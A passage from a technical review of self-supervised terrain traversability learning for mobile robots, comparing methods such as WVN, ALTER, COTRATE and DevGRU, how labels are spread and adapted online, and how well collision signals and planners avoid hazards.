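In one failure, the smaller network gave a low cost to vegetation outside the camera's view, so the vehicle drove towards it and got stuck in a dead end. The systems that filled in the map predicted a high cost there and took a longer route along the trail.

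The training data contained no traffic cones, and without CVaR, TravSUITE planned a path through the cones on the trail. The hand-designed formula also underestimated their cost. With CVaR, the vehicle left the trail and drove around them through the grass.

CVaR helped because TravSUITE predicts a range of costs for each cell, and the range for the cones was apparently wide enough to include high costs. If it had been narrow and low, CVaR would have changed little.

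The software also adjusts its caution to the vehicle's speed. Above 5 m/s, it gradually shifts towards planning for the worst fifth of outcomes, and below 2 m/s, it shifts back towards the average. This helped the vehicle through dense vegetation, but it also makes the vehicle less cautious when it may have slowed for a real obstacle. The full system needed one intervention, which did not involve a collision, so by the team's definition the vehicle had stopped making progress.

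### How far to spread a safe label

TravSUITE labels some undriven ground as a place to stop, whereas FLINT's most successful network learned from labels that extended "safe" from the driven strip to the whole surface beneath it. Bonilla and colleagues also tried spreading the safe label across clusters of similar-looking patches. The table compares both ways of spreading the label with using the strip alone and with human annotations. It gives results on hand-labelled images, where guessing scores 0.5, and on the 1.1 km route.

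| Labels | Image score | Interventions | Driven autonomously | Longest stretch without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driven strip only | 0.639 | 8 | 87.5% | 197 m |
| Spread by clusters | 0.948 | 3 | 97.7% | 810 m |
| Spread by surfaces | 0.956 | 3 | 99.0% | 398 m |
| Human annotations | 0.985 | 7 | 96.3% | 280 m |

Spreading the labels by clusters worked almost as well as spreading them by surfaces. The network trained on human annotations had the best image score but needed more interventions than either method. The intervention count doesn't measure the predictor alone, because it includes brief corrections made when the network's prediction about the ground was correct but the planner could not handle a sharp turn.

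The image score measures only whether a network ranks safe ground above dangerous ground. When Bonilla and colleagues counted every patch scoring above 0.5 as safe, the overlap with the human labels was 0.749 for surfaces but only 0.418 for clusters. The cluster network ranked the ground well, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for it.

Spreading labels can also mark hazards as safe. The surface method labels a whole surface safe once the vehicle has covered 5% of it. If that surface is a patch of tall grass with a rock at the far end, the rock gets a safe label too.

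### Whose abilities the labels record

A safe label reflects the abilities of the vehicle that made it, however far the label is spread. Bonilla and colleagues conclude that labels collected by the robot itself can match human ones, but their Husky used labels from an ATV. This transfer worked on one route in the trial, which does not show that it is safe in general.

In DGT-Map's simulated terrain, a jeep could cross the sharp ridge that trapped the long van. The jeep also collected 75 labelled patches per drive, compared with ten for the vehicle that got stuck most often. If developers simply pooled such recordings, the most capable vehicle would supply most of the labels.

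Singh and colleagues instead trained one network on all the vehicles but gave each vehicle its own output. On random routes, a van with relatively little data succeeded 55% of the time, up from 35% with a network trained on its data alone. The jeep improved only from 64% to 70%. The network learned what terrain looks like from every vehicle's data, but each output learned what its own vehicle could cross, so a new vehicle would still need its own recordings.

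### Adding dangers that nobody drove into

Learning from safe driving avoids damaging the vehicle and captures some dangers that a bump sensor would miss, but it doesn't reveal how bad a danger is. Driving around a puddle leaves the same kind of record as driving around a cliff edge, so the software can't learn from these detours which hazard the vehicle could risk if every other route were blocked. The recordings also don't show how close the vehicle came to its limits. Because the test recordings are safe drives too, they can't show how often a predictor would miss a hazard.

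People can supply some of the missing examples. Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues (2025) asked people to mark paths that the robot should not take in difficult scenes, then trained *CRESTE*, a system for city streets, on these paths and the expert's. They report 70% fewer interventions per mission than with existing methods, but the system also used a new way of interpreting images, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the marked paths.

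*SyNeT* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) created dangerous examples without a robot or a human annotator. In 20% of the training images, an image generator added objects such as rocks, logs and tree stumps to safe ground, and the software labelled those pixels as impassable. The team applied the method to V-STRONG, which uses segmentation to extend safe labels and treats the remaining ground as probably unsafe.

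On test images with painted obstacles, the share of impassable pixels that the network scored as safe fell from 13.3% to 9.7%. The share also fell on unaltered photographs, from 9.7% to 8.3%, which suggests that the network had not simply learned to recognise the generator's work. Distorted objects worked about as well as realistic ones. Kim and colleagues tested the networks on images and measured their running speed on a robot's computer, but did not test whether a robot would hit fewer obstacles. Someone also has to choose what the generator paints, and a list of rocks and logs would omit hazards such as thin ice.

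## COTRATE and earlier robots that learn while driving

When BADGR failed in a new area, it needed three more hours of data and further training before it could drive there. Other robots, such as SALON, update their predictor during the drive, which cuts the delay to minutes or less. This works well when the new area differs only in appearance and another sensor still supplies correct labels. In one test on recorded drives, 45 seconds of learning raised a camera network's overlap with hand-drawn labels from 0.26 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect. It works less well when the labels are wrong, and it can't help with ground the robot hasn't encountered yet.

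### LAGR: labels from nearby ground

From 2005 to 2008, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR), in which eight laboratories wrote navigation software for identical robots. Each month, DARPA staff loaded the software onto a robot of their own and sent it through an unfamiliar course several times, expecting later runs to go better. The robot weighed about 100 kg, moved at walking pace and carried two pairs of stereo cameras, an IMU, wheel encoders and a bumper with switches.

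Stereo cameras measure distance by comparing two views, which is accurate only at short range. A robot that relied on them alone could drive deep into a dead end before it detected the far wall. Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, describes a method called learning from stereo, which uses stereo measurements of nearby ground to label distant ground. If stereo identifies a bush as an obstacle from 5 m away, the software finds the same bush in an image taken from 30 m away and labels it there too. A classifier trained on such images can recognise similar bushes before stereo can measure them. With this method, one team's robot could judge ground 35 to 40 m ahead.

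Other labels came from contact. One team trained a camera classifier on bumper hits and wheel current. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) sorted IMU readings, wheel slip and motor current into terrain types without human labels and paired the result with an image classifier. Its system was among the top three in DARPA's tests. *Autonomous off-road navigation with end-to-end learning for the LAGR program* (2008) combined both ideas by using a few readings from the robot's contact with the ground to train a short-range classifier based on shape, which then labelled images for a long-range one. According to the paper, the long-range classifier was effective in varying light.

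According to Chen, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-on-the-Drive*, however, one group whose robot learned from stereo named stereo's unreliability under changing light and appearance as a key limitation. The stereo system and the image classifier used the same cameras, so a change in light could cause errors in both the classifier and the stereo labels that should have corrected it.

### Wild Visual Navigation: a few minutes of walking

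Mattamala, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Wild Visual Navigation*, taught a four-legged ANYmal robot to recognise passable ground after a person had steered it around for a few minutes. Their system, WVN, takes its labels from the gap between the commanded velocity c and the achieved velocity v:

error = ½ · [(c₁ − v₁)² + (c₂ − v₂)²]

label = 1 / (1 + exp(k · (error − t)))

The subscripts stand for forward and sideways motion. The team sets t, the error at which the label is 0.5, and k, which controls how sharply the label changes around that point. With t = 0.1 and k = 20, if a robot is told to walk at 1 m/s and walks at 0.9 m/s, the label is 0.87. If it walks at only 0.2 m/s, the label is 0.01.

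WVN starts with a network already trained on a large image collection, because a few minutes of data would be too little to train an image network from scratch. This network turns each pixel into up to 384 numbers that are similar for similar surfaces. WVN then divides the image into about 100 segments, and a small second network learns to convert each segment's numbers into a traversability score.

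Most segments show ground that the robot never touched. WVN labels them 0, but gives little weight to those that resemble ground it has walked on. It measures resemblance with an autoencoder, as Richter and Roy did, but applies it to the segments' features instead of raw pixels. If e is a segment's reconstruction error, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the errors on walked ground, the confidence is 1 when e is below m and otherwise

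confidence = exp(−(e − m)² / (2 · (w · s)²))

The weight of the 0 label is 1 minus the confidence. With the usual setting of w = 2, a segment whose error is three standard deviations above the mean has a confidence of 0.32, so its 0 label gets a weight of 0.68. Unfamiliar ground therefore counts as impassable until the robot walks on it. In *Self-Supervised Traversability Learning with Online Prototype Adaptation for Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, Bu, Sun and colleagues (2025) warn that autoencoders can also reconstruct impassable ground well. WVN would then give the 0 label for that ground almost no weight, and the network could score it as safe.

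In a park, WVN's predictions were poor after 21 seconds of training, but after two minutes they separated dirt from trees. In a wood, the robot reached all eight goals after a two-minute demonstration, although the operator had deliberately placed goals behind trees. WVN marked closed glass doors as impassable, while a map based on shape showed them as open.

The clearest failure came on a park footpath, which the robot followed on three runs of 0.5 to 1.4 km. For one run, the team raised w to 3 and doubled the permitted rate of false positives to 0.3. At that w, the segment in the earlier example has a confidence of 0.61, so its 0 label counts for much less. The robot headed for patches that *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation* (2023), the first paper on the system, describes as very muddy grass, and a person had to correct its course. The team had switched learning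 off after the demonstration so that the robot would keep to the path, but more learning might not have helped, because a robot that walks through mud at the commanded speed will label it as passable.

Bonilla and colleagues found much weaker results when they rebuilt WVN's learning method and replayed 24 recordings from a wheeled Husky. They used the method's scores to rank the driven path against 100 random alternatives. On average, the driven path ranked at the 54th percentile, where lower is better and 50 is no better than random. FLINT's three self-supervised networks, which did not learn during the drive, ranked it between the 18th and 27th percentiles on average. The rebuilt version may not match the original, and the Husky's driver may have passed up other good paths. Even so, the result suggests that WVN's success on ANYmal may not carry over to other robots.

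### What 45 seconds of learning can repair

Chen and colleagues' system, ALTER, labels earlier camera images using lidar measurements within 30 m of a full-size all-terrain vehicle's path. Lidar doesn't depend on daylight. From these labels, the camera network learns to judge terrain up to 100 m away. Anything at least 1 m tall gets a traversal cost of 10. Lower ground gets up to 6, depending on its slope and how flat its surface is.

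The team tested ALTER on recordings from green forests in Pittsburgh and dry, yellow hills in California. Before each test, the network had learned only from the other landscape. It then had 45 seconds to learn from the new one, and the team measured how closely its predictions over the next 30 seconds overlapped with hand-drawn areas of low, medium and high traversal cost.

| Recording | Without adaptation | After 45 seconds | Lidar alone |
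|---|---|---|---|
| Forest 1 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Forest 2 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Hills 1 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Hills 2 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Adaptation helped most in the hills, where the network trained in the forest at first did far worse than lidar alone but outperformed it after 45 seconds of adaptation. This is strong evidence that adaptation can compensate for a change in the colour and texture of vegetation, although ALTER did not steer the vehicle in these tests.

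### Learning new ground without forgetting old ground

A network trained only on its latest data can overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. ALTER reduces it by keeping separate output layers for places that look different and choosing the one that best matches the current image. In a test that moved from forest to hills, after earlier training on both, the average overlap in the first 15 seconds of each landscape was 0.64 with this selection and 0.39 without it.

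Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning for Traversability Prediction with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation*, measured forgetting as a Jackal robot's traction predictor learned five sites in turn: a park path, river gravel, sand, a bike path and a forest. Their method uses a second network to generate imitations of earlier terrain, so it stores no old recordings. The old predictor labels these imitations. The software discards those whose labels are too uncertain and uses the rest to update the generating network.

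The first column of results below shows how much the prediction error for the park had grown by the time the predictor had learned all five sites. The team then sent the robot back to the park for three trials with each method. They had kept the park's grass out of the training data, so they counted the robot staying off it as a success.

| Method | Growth in error | Reached the goal | Stayed off the grass |
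|---|---|---|---|
| Latest data only, as in WVN | 2.56 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Stored examples, with a growing memory | 1.55 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Imitations without the uncertainty filter | 1.82 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Imitations with the filter | 1.45 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The error is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the predictor assigned to the measured traction. An increase of 2.56 means this density typically fell to about a thirteenth of its best value, and an increase of 1.45 means it fell to about a quarter. Retraining on all the old data still left an increase of 0.76, so some of the increase came from fitting one predictor to five different sites.

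Forgetting alone doesn't explain the results on the grass, because the method with stored examples forgot only slightly more than the best method but entered the grass every time. Three trials are also very few. Park grass may be quite safe for a Jackal, so the test shows whether the robot recognised unfamiliar ground rather than whether it avoided danger.

Remembering earlier data reduced accuracy on gravel, the second site, where Lee and colleagues' method had an error of 0.71, compared with 0.13 for the predictor trained only on the latest data.

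### How COTRATE scores terrain on different robots

WVN needs a velocity threshold for each robot, and its labels record whether the robot kept up its speed but not how hard the motors worked. In *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments*, Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) replaced the hand-written label with a learned comparison. Their system, COTRATE, measures how much the current ground feels like asphalt.

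COTRATE takes in all the robot's internal signals, such as acceleration, joint movement, motor current and speed. The four-legged Spot has 129 of these signals and the wheeled Husky has 33. A network related to the autoencoder compresses each stretch of readings into 16 numbers. Training makes these numbers more similar for stretches recorded within 1.6 seconds of each other, because such stretches usually come from the same ground.

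A person then drives the robot for five minutes on a smooth surface. The average of the 16 numbers over that drive becomes the reference, a, and any later stretch, p, gets the score

score = (a · p) / (|a| · |p|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction. With two numbers instead of 16, and a reference of (1, 0), cobblestones at (0.8, 0.6) score 0.8 and sand at (0.3, 0.95) scores 0.3. The software projects the scores onto earlier camera images and extends them to ground that looks very similar. A visual network then learns to make each image patch's similarity to asphalt match its score.

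The method needs no formula for each robot, but Hindel and colleagues still had to choose the reference surface, use one second of readings for Spot and ten for Husky, and tune the training on Husky partly to make the scores agree with motor effort. The scores' correlation with effort was 0.90 on Spot and 0.64 on Husky, where the strong vibration on coarse gravel dominated the scores. Without the foot sensors, Spot's correlation fell to 0.17. The method also rates a surface as harder to cross the less it feels like asphalt, which would be wrong for soft ground that takes little effort.

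To limit forgetting, COTRATE keeps a memory of just 200 sets of visual features. It selects them by repeatedly adding the set least like those already chosen, so that they cover as many kinds of ground as possible. As new data arrives, training penalises the network for changing its predictions on the stored features. In a test with Spot, this raised the overlap between predictions and hand labels in camera images from 8% to 33%. Memories of 20 and 2,000 sets both did worse than 200.

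### COTRATE's results at three sites

The team recorded about 50,000 images on 11 kinds of ground over four months. They trained the visual network on one terrain after another, with a single pass through each, and tested it at three distant sites. Each test used 50 starting positions. The table gives the effort of the chosen paths (lower is better) for three of the six combinations of robot and site.

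| Method | Spot, site 1 | Spot, site 2 | Husky, site 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WVN | 9.57 | 3.87 | 12.75 |
| Imitated data, as in Lee and colleagues | 8.42 | 9.41 | 10.54 |
| Separate models, as in ALTER | 7.12 | 4.51 | 11.10 |
| COTRATE | 7.02 | 3.28 | 9.57 |

Hindel and colleagues report that their method had the lowest average effort at all three sites on both robots. Its lead was sometimes small, such as 0.10 at Spot's first site, where results varied by about 0.56 between trials. Lee and colleagues' approach did best in their own paper but poorly in these tests, which shows how much such comparisons depend on the data and on who sets up the rival methods.

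Effort in these tests is the average motor current recorded on each type of ground during training, multiplied by the distance the path covers on it. This measure shows whether COTRATE picked easy ground, but not how often it would miss a hazard.

The system was worst at telling bare dirt from sand. On Spot, the overlap for bare dirt was 0.9%. Hindel and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the dirt path used in training and the playground dirt in the test, which looked like sand. But a network trained on all the terrains together reached 49%, so the recordings contained useful information about dirt. Learning sand later may have overwritten some of what the system had learned about dirt, although the joint network's 30 passes through the data may also explain some of the gap.

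COTRATE handled differences between robots better. In a forest, Husky drove easily over low branches that trapped Spot's legs, and the scores from each robot's sensors reflected this difference. After further training on the other robot's forest data, each robot's visual network scored the forest much as the other robot had. A robot could therefore start with a network trained on another robot's data and correct it using its own, provided that it gets through its first attempts.

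### Light, weather and season

On Husky, COTRATE's overlap for coarse gravel was 0%, and the network trained on all the data at once reached only 0.02%. Hindel and colleagues attribute both results to strong light. They saw the same problem on cobblestones, where the overlap was 17% on Husky and 35% on Spot.

The best example of new labels repairing a failing image classifier is *Self-Supervised Visual Terrain Classification from Unsupervised Acoustic Feature Learning* (2019), which used the sound of the wheels to label terrain in camera images. In recordings made at dusk, with artificial light and blurred images, the image network no longer recognised the ground reliably, but the sound classifier still labelled 93.1% of the clips correctly. After ten more passes of training with these labels, the image network was right in most scenes, though the paper shows the improvement only in example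 images and doesn't measure it. The retraining worked because wheels sound much the same in the dark, whereas the stereo labels used in LAGR could fail along with the image classifier.

According to the 2019 paper, rain and wind change the sound. When the team added strong artificial noise, the labels became no better than chance.

A camera may give a network nothing to learn from at night. *MAMMOTH* (2026) reports that navigation systems using only colour cameras could not operate at night. Its own system addressed this by combining several sensors rather than by further learning, and reportedly did better at night than the others did by day.

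Shadows mostly cause false alarms. *Self-Supervised Traversability Prediction by Learning to Reconstruct Safe Terrain* (2022) reports that an autoencoder trained on driven ground sometimes marked the vehicle's own shadow as high-risk terrain, and lists this as one of the model's main limitations. Dark patches of sand also scored riskier than similar sand in the sun. Driving through more shadows would teach the network that dark ground can be safe, but it might then rate a dark hole as safe too.

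*AdVENTR* (2023), which describes a navigation system for wheeled and legged robots, also lists lighting changes and motion blur among the system's weaknesses, and *EVORA* predicts problems from changes in light or season. None of these papers gives a failure rate for a particular level of light.

Snow can remove the measurements that labels depend on. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022) describes snow so bright and uniform that stereo cameras could not measure depth, which left the robot's terrain map empty. In deep snow, the map was misleading because it could not distinguish soft ground from hard. Slip or foot sensors would still provide labels in both cases, but only once the robot was standing in the snow.

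Bu and colleagues handle seasonal change by continually updating a set of typical features from the ground their vehicle has just crossed and scoring other ground by its resemblance to those features. They report better results than recent methods on data from several seasons and places, and their vehicle completed a 5.5 km autonomous drive. The approach suits gradual changes, such as grass turning yellow. It helps less when fresh snow covers both a road and the ditch beside it, because the two then look the same.

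### The first encounter comes before the label

A robot that learns from contact has to touch the ground before it gets a label. A first mistake on gravel wastes a little energy, but a first mistake on thin ice may destroy the robot. Lidar and stereo can supply labels without contact, but only for hazards that have a distinctive shape.

Processing adds a further delay. ALTER collects ten seconds of data and then trains for ten seconds. At 10 m/s, the vehicle covers 200 m in those 20 seconds, twice the range of its camera network. COTRATE produces new scores every five minutes, and a robot moving at 1 m/s covers 300 m in that time.

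A robot therefore needs a way to be cautious that doesn't depend on the new label. *Deep Probabilistic Traversability with Test-time Adaptation for Uncertainty-aware Planetary Rover Navigation* (2024) presents a method that updates its predictions from the wheel slip measured along a rover's path and predicts which regions ahead are uncertain and risky. ALTER falls back on lidar when the camera image is unlike anything in its memory, and WVN treats unfamiliar ground as impassable.

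Such caution can prevent the robot from learning. If it wrongly avoids a safe meadow, it never gets the label that would correct its prediction. The robot can correct the opposite mistake, trusting a patch of mud, because the next crossing will produce a low label, provided the robot doesn't get stuck. WVN relies on a person to correct excess caution by walking the robot across ground that it would otherwise avoid.

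### When the label is wrong

Learning while driving also spreads mistakes quickly. ALTER's height rule gives 1.2 m grass the same cost as a wall, so the camera network can learn to assign a high cost to passable grass all the way to the horizon. A 40 cm log gets a cost of at most 6 out of 10, so the network can learn to treat it like rough grass. WVN, like WayFAST, gives a log a good label if the robot climbs over it at full speed. If a hidden root stops the robot, the low label can lower the score of the harmless grass around the root.

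Each error matters more when a robot learns from a small amount of recent data. ALTER trains on ten images at a time, so one bad image is a tenth of the batch, whereas one bad image would hardly matter among the roughly 43,000 examples from BADGR's three extra hours.

Chen and colleagues tested a related fault by blanking out the camera for 20 to 50 seconds while the lidar kept producing correct labels. A version of ALTER that never stopped training and always used its latest model kept learning from the blank images and was slow to recover when the picture returned. Its overlap over the whole forest test was 0.30, worse than the 0.40 for lidar alone. The full system switched to lidar during the failure and scored 0.52.

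The full system uses a newly trained model only if its predictions match the last 20 seconds of labels closely enough. This check catches a blank camera, because the labels can't be predicted from blank images, but it would miss the mislabeled tall grass, because the predictions of a network that has learned the wrong label still match that label.

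## Indoor robots trained without collisions

Many indoor robots steer with a network trained only on recordings of people driving a robot without hitting anything. Like TravSUITE's outdoor recordings, these contain almost no examples of the robot drifting off a safe path. DevGRU, an indoor system from 2026, did better in tests after its developers added about 10,000 examples built from its own collisions. A simulated benchmark from October 2026 compared several signals that might help predict collisions and found that movement history worked best. This was mainly because a blocked robot often repeats the same move, so movement history can't predict a first contact.

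### Copying drivers who don't crash

*Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (Guerrier, Soma et al., 2026) tested five of these networks on real robots. Each network compares the current camera image with a stored image of the next place on the route, then outputs a movement towards it. In a straight corridor less than 4 m long, GNM and ViNT each completed three trials without a collision, while the other three networks collided in eight of their nine combined trials. On a 28 m loop through an office, ViNT collided in one of ten trials and NaviBridger in nine.

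Guerrier and colleagues blame a shortage of collisions and recoveries in the training data and the networks' lack of explicit reasoning about the shape of a room. They did not retrain any of the networks to test this. ViNT was trained on the same kind of recordings and rarely collided, so the shortage of collisions in the data can't be the whole explanation.

### DevGRU's replayed collisions

In *DevGRU*, Han, Kim and Kim (2026) added collisions to the training data and retrained their network. Their wheeled robot follows a route that a person has already driven. The route is stored as a series of positions and depth images, in which each pixel gives a distance. The network takes the robot's last six depth images and positions and the next stored point, and outputs the next five positions to drive through.

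The robot tracks its position by how far its wheels turn, and small errors build up. If its heading is wrong by one degree, a point 20 m ahead shifts about 35 cm to one side, which may put it inside a wall. The network therefore also outputs a corrected position for the stored point. A separate predictor estimates the chance of a collision from the latest depth image. When that chance is high, the software applies the same correction to all the remaining points on the route.

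A person first drove the robot through five campus buildings, which gave about 10,000 collision-free training examples. The team trained a base network on these and let it drive in the same buildings while a person recorded every collision. For each collision, the team used the stored route to calculate the path the robot should have taken, and paired that path with the robot's sensor readings. This gave about 10,000 more examples, and the team trained a new network on both sets. BADGR's labels record only that a crash happened, whereas the second set of examples also shows how to avoid it.

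Han and colleagues evaluate the robot mainly by success weighted by path length (SPL). A run scores 0 if the robot collides or runs out of time. Otherwise, its score is the length of the shortest route divided by the distance driven. They also report the share of stored points that the robot reached, but not a collision rate. The table compares three versions of the system on two routes.

| Version | SPL | Stored points reached |
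|---|---|---|
| Base network, no collision examples | 0.25 | 82% |
| With collision examples | 0.49 | 73% |
| With collision examples and route correction | 0.73 | 99% |

The full system needed both changes. Adding the collision examples almost doubled the SPL, but the robot reached fewer of the stored points. Han and colleagues explain that the robot could now avoid an obstacle directly ahead but kept aiming at misplaced points and eventually hit something.

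This test was small. If the team drove each route twice, as in their main test, the three SPL scores are roughly what one, two and three successful runs out of four would give.

In the main test, on nine other routes, the full system had an SPL of 0.80. NavDP, a larger network that also uses depth, had 0.60, and ViNT had 0.15. Training ViNT further on collision-free recordings from the same campus did not help. ViNT uses colour images instead of depth, so the comparison with ViNT doesn't show how much of DevGRU's lead came from the collision examples.

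### Would it avoid a new kind of collision?

The nine main routes were in places the network had not encountered in training, so it had not just memorised particular walls. But these places were on the same campus as those used in training. The paper does not sort the replayed collisions by cause or obstacle. In the one collision it illustrates, a misplaced route point led the robot towards a wall.

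A direct test would leave one kind of obstacle, such as glass doors, out of the replayed collisions and then count how often the robot hit it. New walls look much like familiar ones in a depth image, so a robot that has learned to avoid some walls may easily avoid others. But a depth camera can miss glass and measure the distance to whatever is behind it, and training on more walls would not fix that.

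The closest evidence comes from Wang, Cheng and colleagues' *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026). They collected successful and failed drives in one simulated room and tested their method in two others. A critic network was trained on both kinds of drive to score how good each action was. The policy was trained only on the successful drives, with more weight on the actions the critic scored highly.

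In the hardest new room, the robot collided in 25.3% of runs, compared with 30.7% for a policy that only imitated the successful drives. The same reinforcement learning method trained without collision data collided in 27.4%. The collision data therefore lowered the rate by only about two percentage points, which is within the variation between runs. When Wang and colleagues trained both networks on all the drives mixed together, the rate rose to 32.4%, probably because the policy also imitated moves that had led to crashes.

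### Successful runs that hit the furniture

In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) tested six agents, programs that steer a robot by following instructions in everyday language, such as "walk past the sofa and stop at the kitchen door". The tests took place in simulated homes. Researchers usually score these agents on whether they reach the goal, which leaves out what they hit on the way.

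The Habitat simulator can let a robot slide along a wall after hitting it. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested nine navigation networks in a real room and in a scanned copy of it. With sliding on, success in the simulator barely predicted success on the real robot, with a correlation of 0.18. Turning sliding off raised the correlation to 0.844.

Pham and colleagues found contact in 38.5% to 56.8% of successful runs with sliding on, depending on the agent. Turning sliding off, so that a robot that drove at an obstacle stayed in place, lowered success rates by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points.

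### Which signals predict a collision

With sliding off, Pham and colleagues then measured how well several signals predicted a collision within the next three actions. They used AUROC, the measure called AUC in EVORA's tests. It is the chance that a signal rates a random moment before a collision as riskier than a random safe moment, so guessing scores 0.5. For example, if a signal gives two moments before a collision scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two safe moments 0.5 and 0.1, it correctly ranks three of the four pairs that contain one moment of each kind, and its AUROC is 0.75.

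Some signals came from the agents' own outputs, such as how evenly an agent spread its scores over the possible actions and how likely it was to stop. The depth signal was the clearance the robot would have after its next step forward. The history signal was whether the robot was within 1 cm of a position where an earlier step forward had failed, and facing almost the same way as it had then. The table gives the range across agents.

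| Signal | AUROC, all positions | AUROC, positions with no earlier stall |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' own outputs | 0.301–0.673 | 0.478–0.645 |
| Depth | 0.759–0.832 | 0.714–0.851 |
| Movement history | 0.862–0.981 | Cannot warn |

The lowest AUROC, 0.301, came from one agent's probability of stopping, which tended to be lower before a collision. An AUROC this far below 0.5 is still informative, because reversing the signal raises it to 0.699. For another agent the same signal scored 0.524, so reversing it would not have helped. Developers would have to work out how each agent's outputs relate to collisions.

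The agents' scores were also little help in finding a safer action. Only 0.4% to 4.0% of risky decisions had a safe alternative that scored almost as high as the agent's first choice.

### First contact and repeated contact

Movement history predicted collisions so well because a blocked step in the simulator almost always fails again from the same position, and the agents often repeated such steps. For the agent ETP-R1, the history signal flagged 28,428 steps, all of which ended in a collision.

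Its high score therefore depends on how often the agents got stuck. ETP-R1 made an average of 18.1 blocked moves per run in 2.6 separate contacts, or about seven blocked moves per contact. History can't predict the first of the seven, so a robot that relied on this signal alone could still hit every obstacle once. It can predict the other six, or 86% of the blocked moves, which is close to the 85.3% that Pham and colleagues measured.

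They confirmed the difference with a guard, a program that stops a risky step forward and turns the robot towards a clearer path. The table shows ETP-R1's results with sliding off. A separate contact is an unbroken series of blocked moves.

| Signal used by the guard | Reached the goal | Reached it without contact | Blocked moves per run | Separate contacts per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 50.5% | 29.1% | 18.1 | 2.60 |
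| History | 57.6% | 29.1% | 4.4 | 3.51 |
| Depth | 52.9% | 39.2% | 13.2 | 2.05 |
| Both | 57.4% | 39.2% | 3.2 | 2.65 |
| The simulator's own floor map | 62.6% | 61.3% | 0.2 | 0.15 |

With history alone, the agent made 76% fewer blocked moves and reached its goal more often. But it had no more contact-free successes than before, and the number of separate contacts rose by about a third. Pham and colleagues found that the full guard often split one long push against an obstacle into several short contacts, which probably explains the rise here too. Counting only blocked moves would have made the robot seem much better at avoiding obstacles.

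The guard raised the share of contact-free successes by about 10 percentage points when it used depth and by 32 when it used the simulator's own floor map, so the depth version missed a lot. Some edges of the permitted floor area had no visible surface for a depth camera to measure.

### From the simulator to a real robot

The low scores for the agents' outputs are weak evidence about trained collision predictors, because the agents learned to follow instructions and nobody had trained their outputs to estimate collision risk. BADGR's predictor learned from images recorded before each crash, so it could in principle warn of a first contact.

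He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation*, trained a network to score an agent's candidate paths using contact in a simulator where collisions block movement. The network's risk scores separated runs with a collision from runs without one with an AUROC of 0.876. This figure covers whole runs, so it may partly reflect detection of robots that are already stuck, and it can't be compared directly with the figures for the next three actions.

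He and colleagues combined this network with further training of the agent. The share of runs with contact in more than half of the steps fell from 13.4% to 0.3%, but the share with no contact also fell, from 66.6% to 57.6%. As with the history guard, the system reduced repeated contact without preventing first contact. On a real four-legged robot, the system reached the goal without touching anything in 41 of 60 trials, compared with 33 of 60 for the original agent, a difference that could be due to chance.

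Pham and colleagues tested their guard in a simulator, not on a physical robot. In the simulator, "contact" means that the edge of the permitted floor area cut a movement short. The measure doesn't include force or damage, and the simulated homes contain no people or other moving obstacles.

Movement history would probably work less well on a real robot. A second push might move a chair, and the robot may not know its position accurately enough to recognise a place where it was blocked earlier. Kadian and colleagues measured average position errors of about 40 cm from wheel and IMU readings, far more than the history signal's 1 cm tolerance. The signal could still help just after a stall, before the robot has moved far.

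Depth would also be less reliable. The simulated robot had accurate depth in every direction, while many real robots have one forward-facing camera. *CARE* (2025), which adds a geometric safety layer to ViNT and NoMaD, reports that robots still hit obstacles beside them, outside the camera's view.

The best evidence about first contacts on a real robot comes from Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*. They ran JanusVLN, an agent that uses only colour images, on a wheeled robot in ten places, with ten tasks in each. It succeeded in 22% of runs, compared with 61% in simulation. In earlier work by He and colleagues, JanusVLN's success rate fell from 58.0% to 24.8% when the simulator blocked movement instead of allowing sliding. The two studies used different tasks, so the close match between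 24.8% and the real robot's 22% may be a coincidence.

The real robot collided in 51% of its runs. The team ended each run at the first collision, so movement history could not have prevented any of these collisions.

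## How planning leads a robot to its predictor's mistakes

There are four ways a robot can end up on ground that its predictor cannot judge. Every available route may cross such ground. The planner may accept a risk that the predictor estimated correctly, because the route leads quickly to the goal. The predictor may miss a hazard on a path and give the path a good score, which leads the planner to choose it. Or the robot may slip or turn too wide and leave the path that the predictor scored.

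The crash would look much the same in all four cases, but the remedies differ. Training the predictor to recognise logs, for example, helps with a missed hazard but not with a planner that accepts a known risk. Missed hazards are especially hard to catch in advance, because a predictor can do well on ordinary tests and still be badly wrong about the paths its planner picks. In simulations, this happens with some learned models and hardly at all with others. Field trials of outdoor robots have not tested for it.

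### When no route is good

A penalty like EVORA's doesn't keep a robot off unfamiliar ground if every path crosses it, so the planner also needs to be able to reject all the paths.

*EGT* (Mundane, Manoharan and Singh, 2026) describes a planner that normally accepts a path only if the predicted chance of completing it is at least 80%. If no path qualifies, the planner lowers the requirement to slightly below the best candidate's predicted chance, but never below a fixed minimum. If that minimum were 50%, for example, the robot would drive when its best candidate had a 72% chance, but would stay where it was and generate new paths when the best had a 40% chance.

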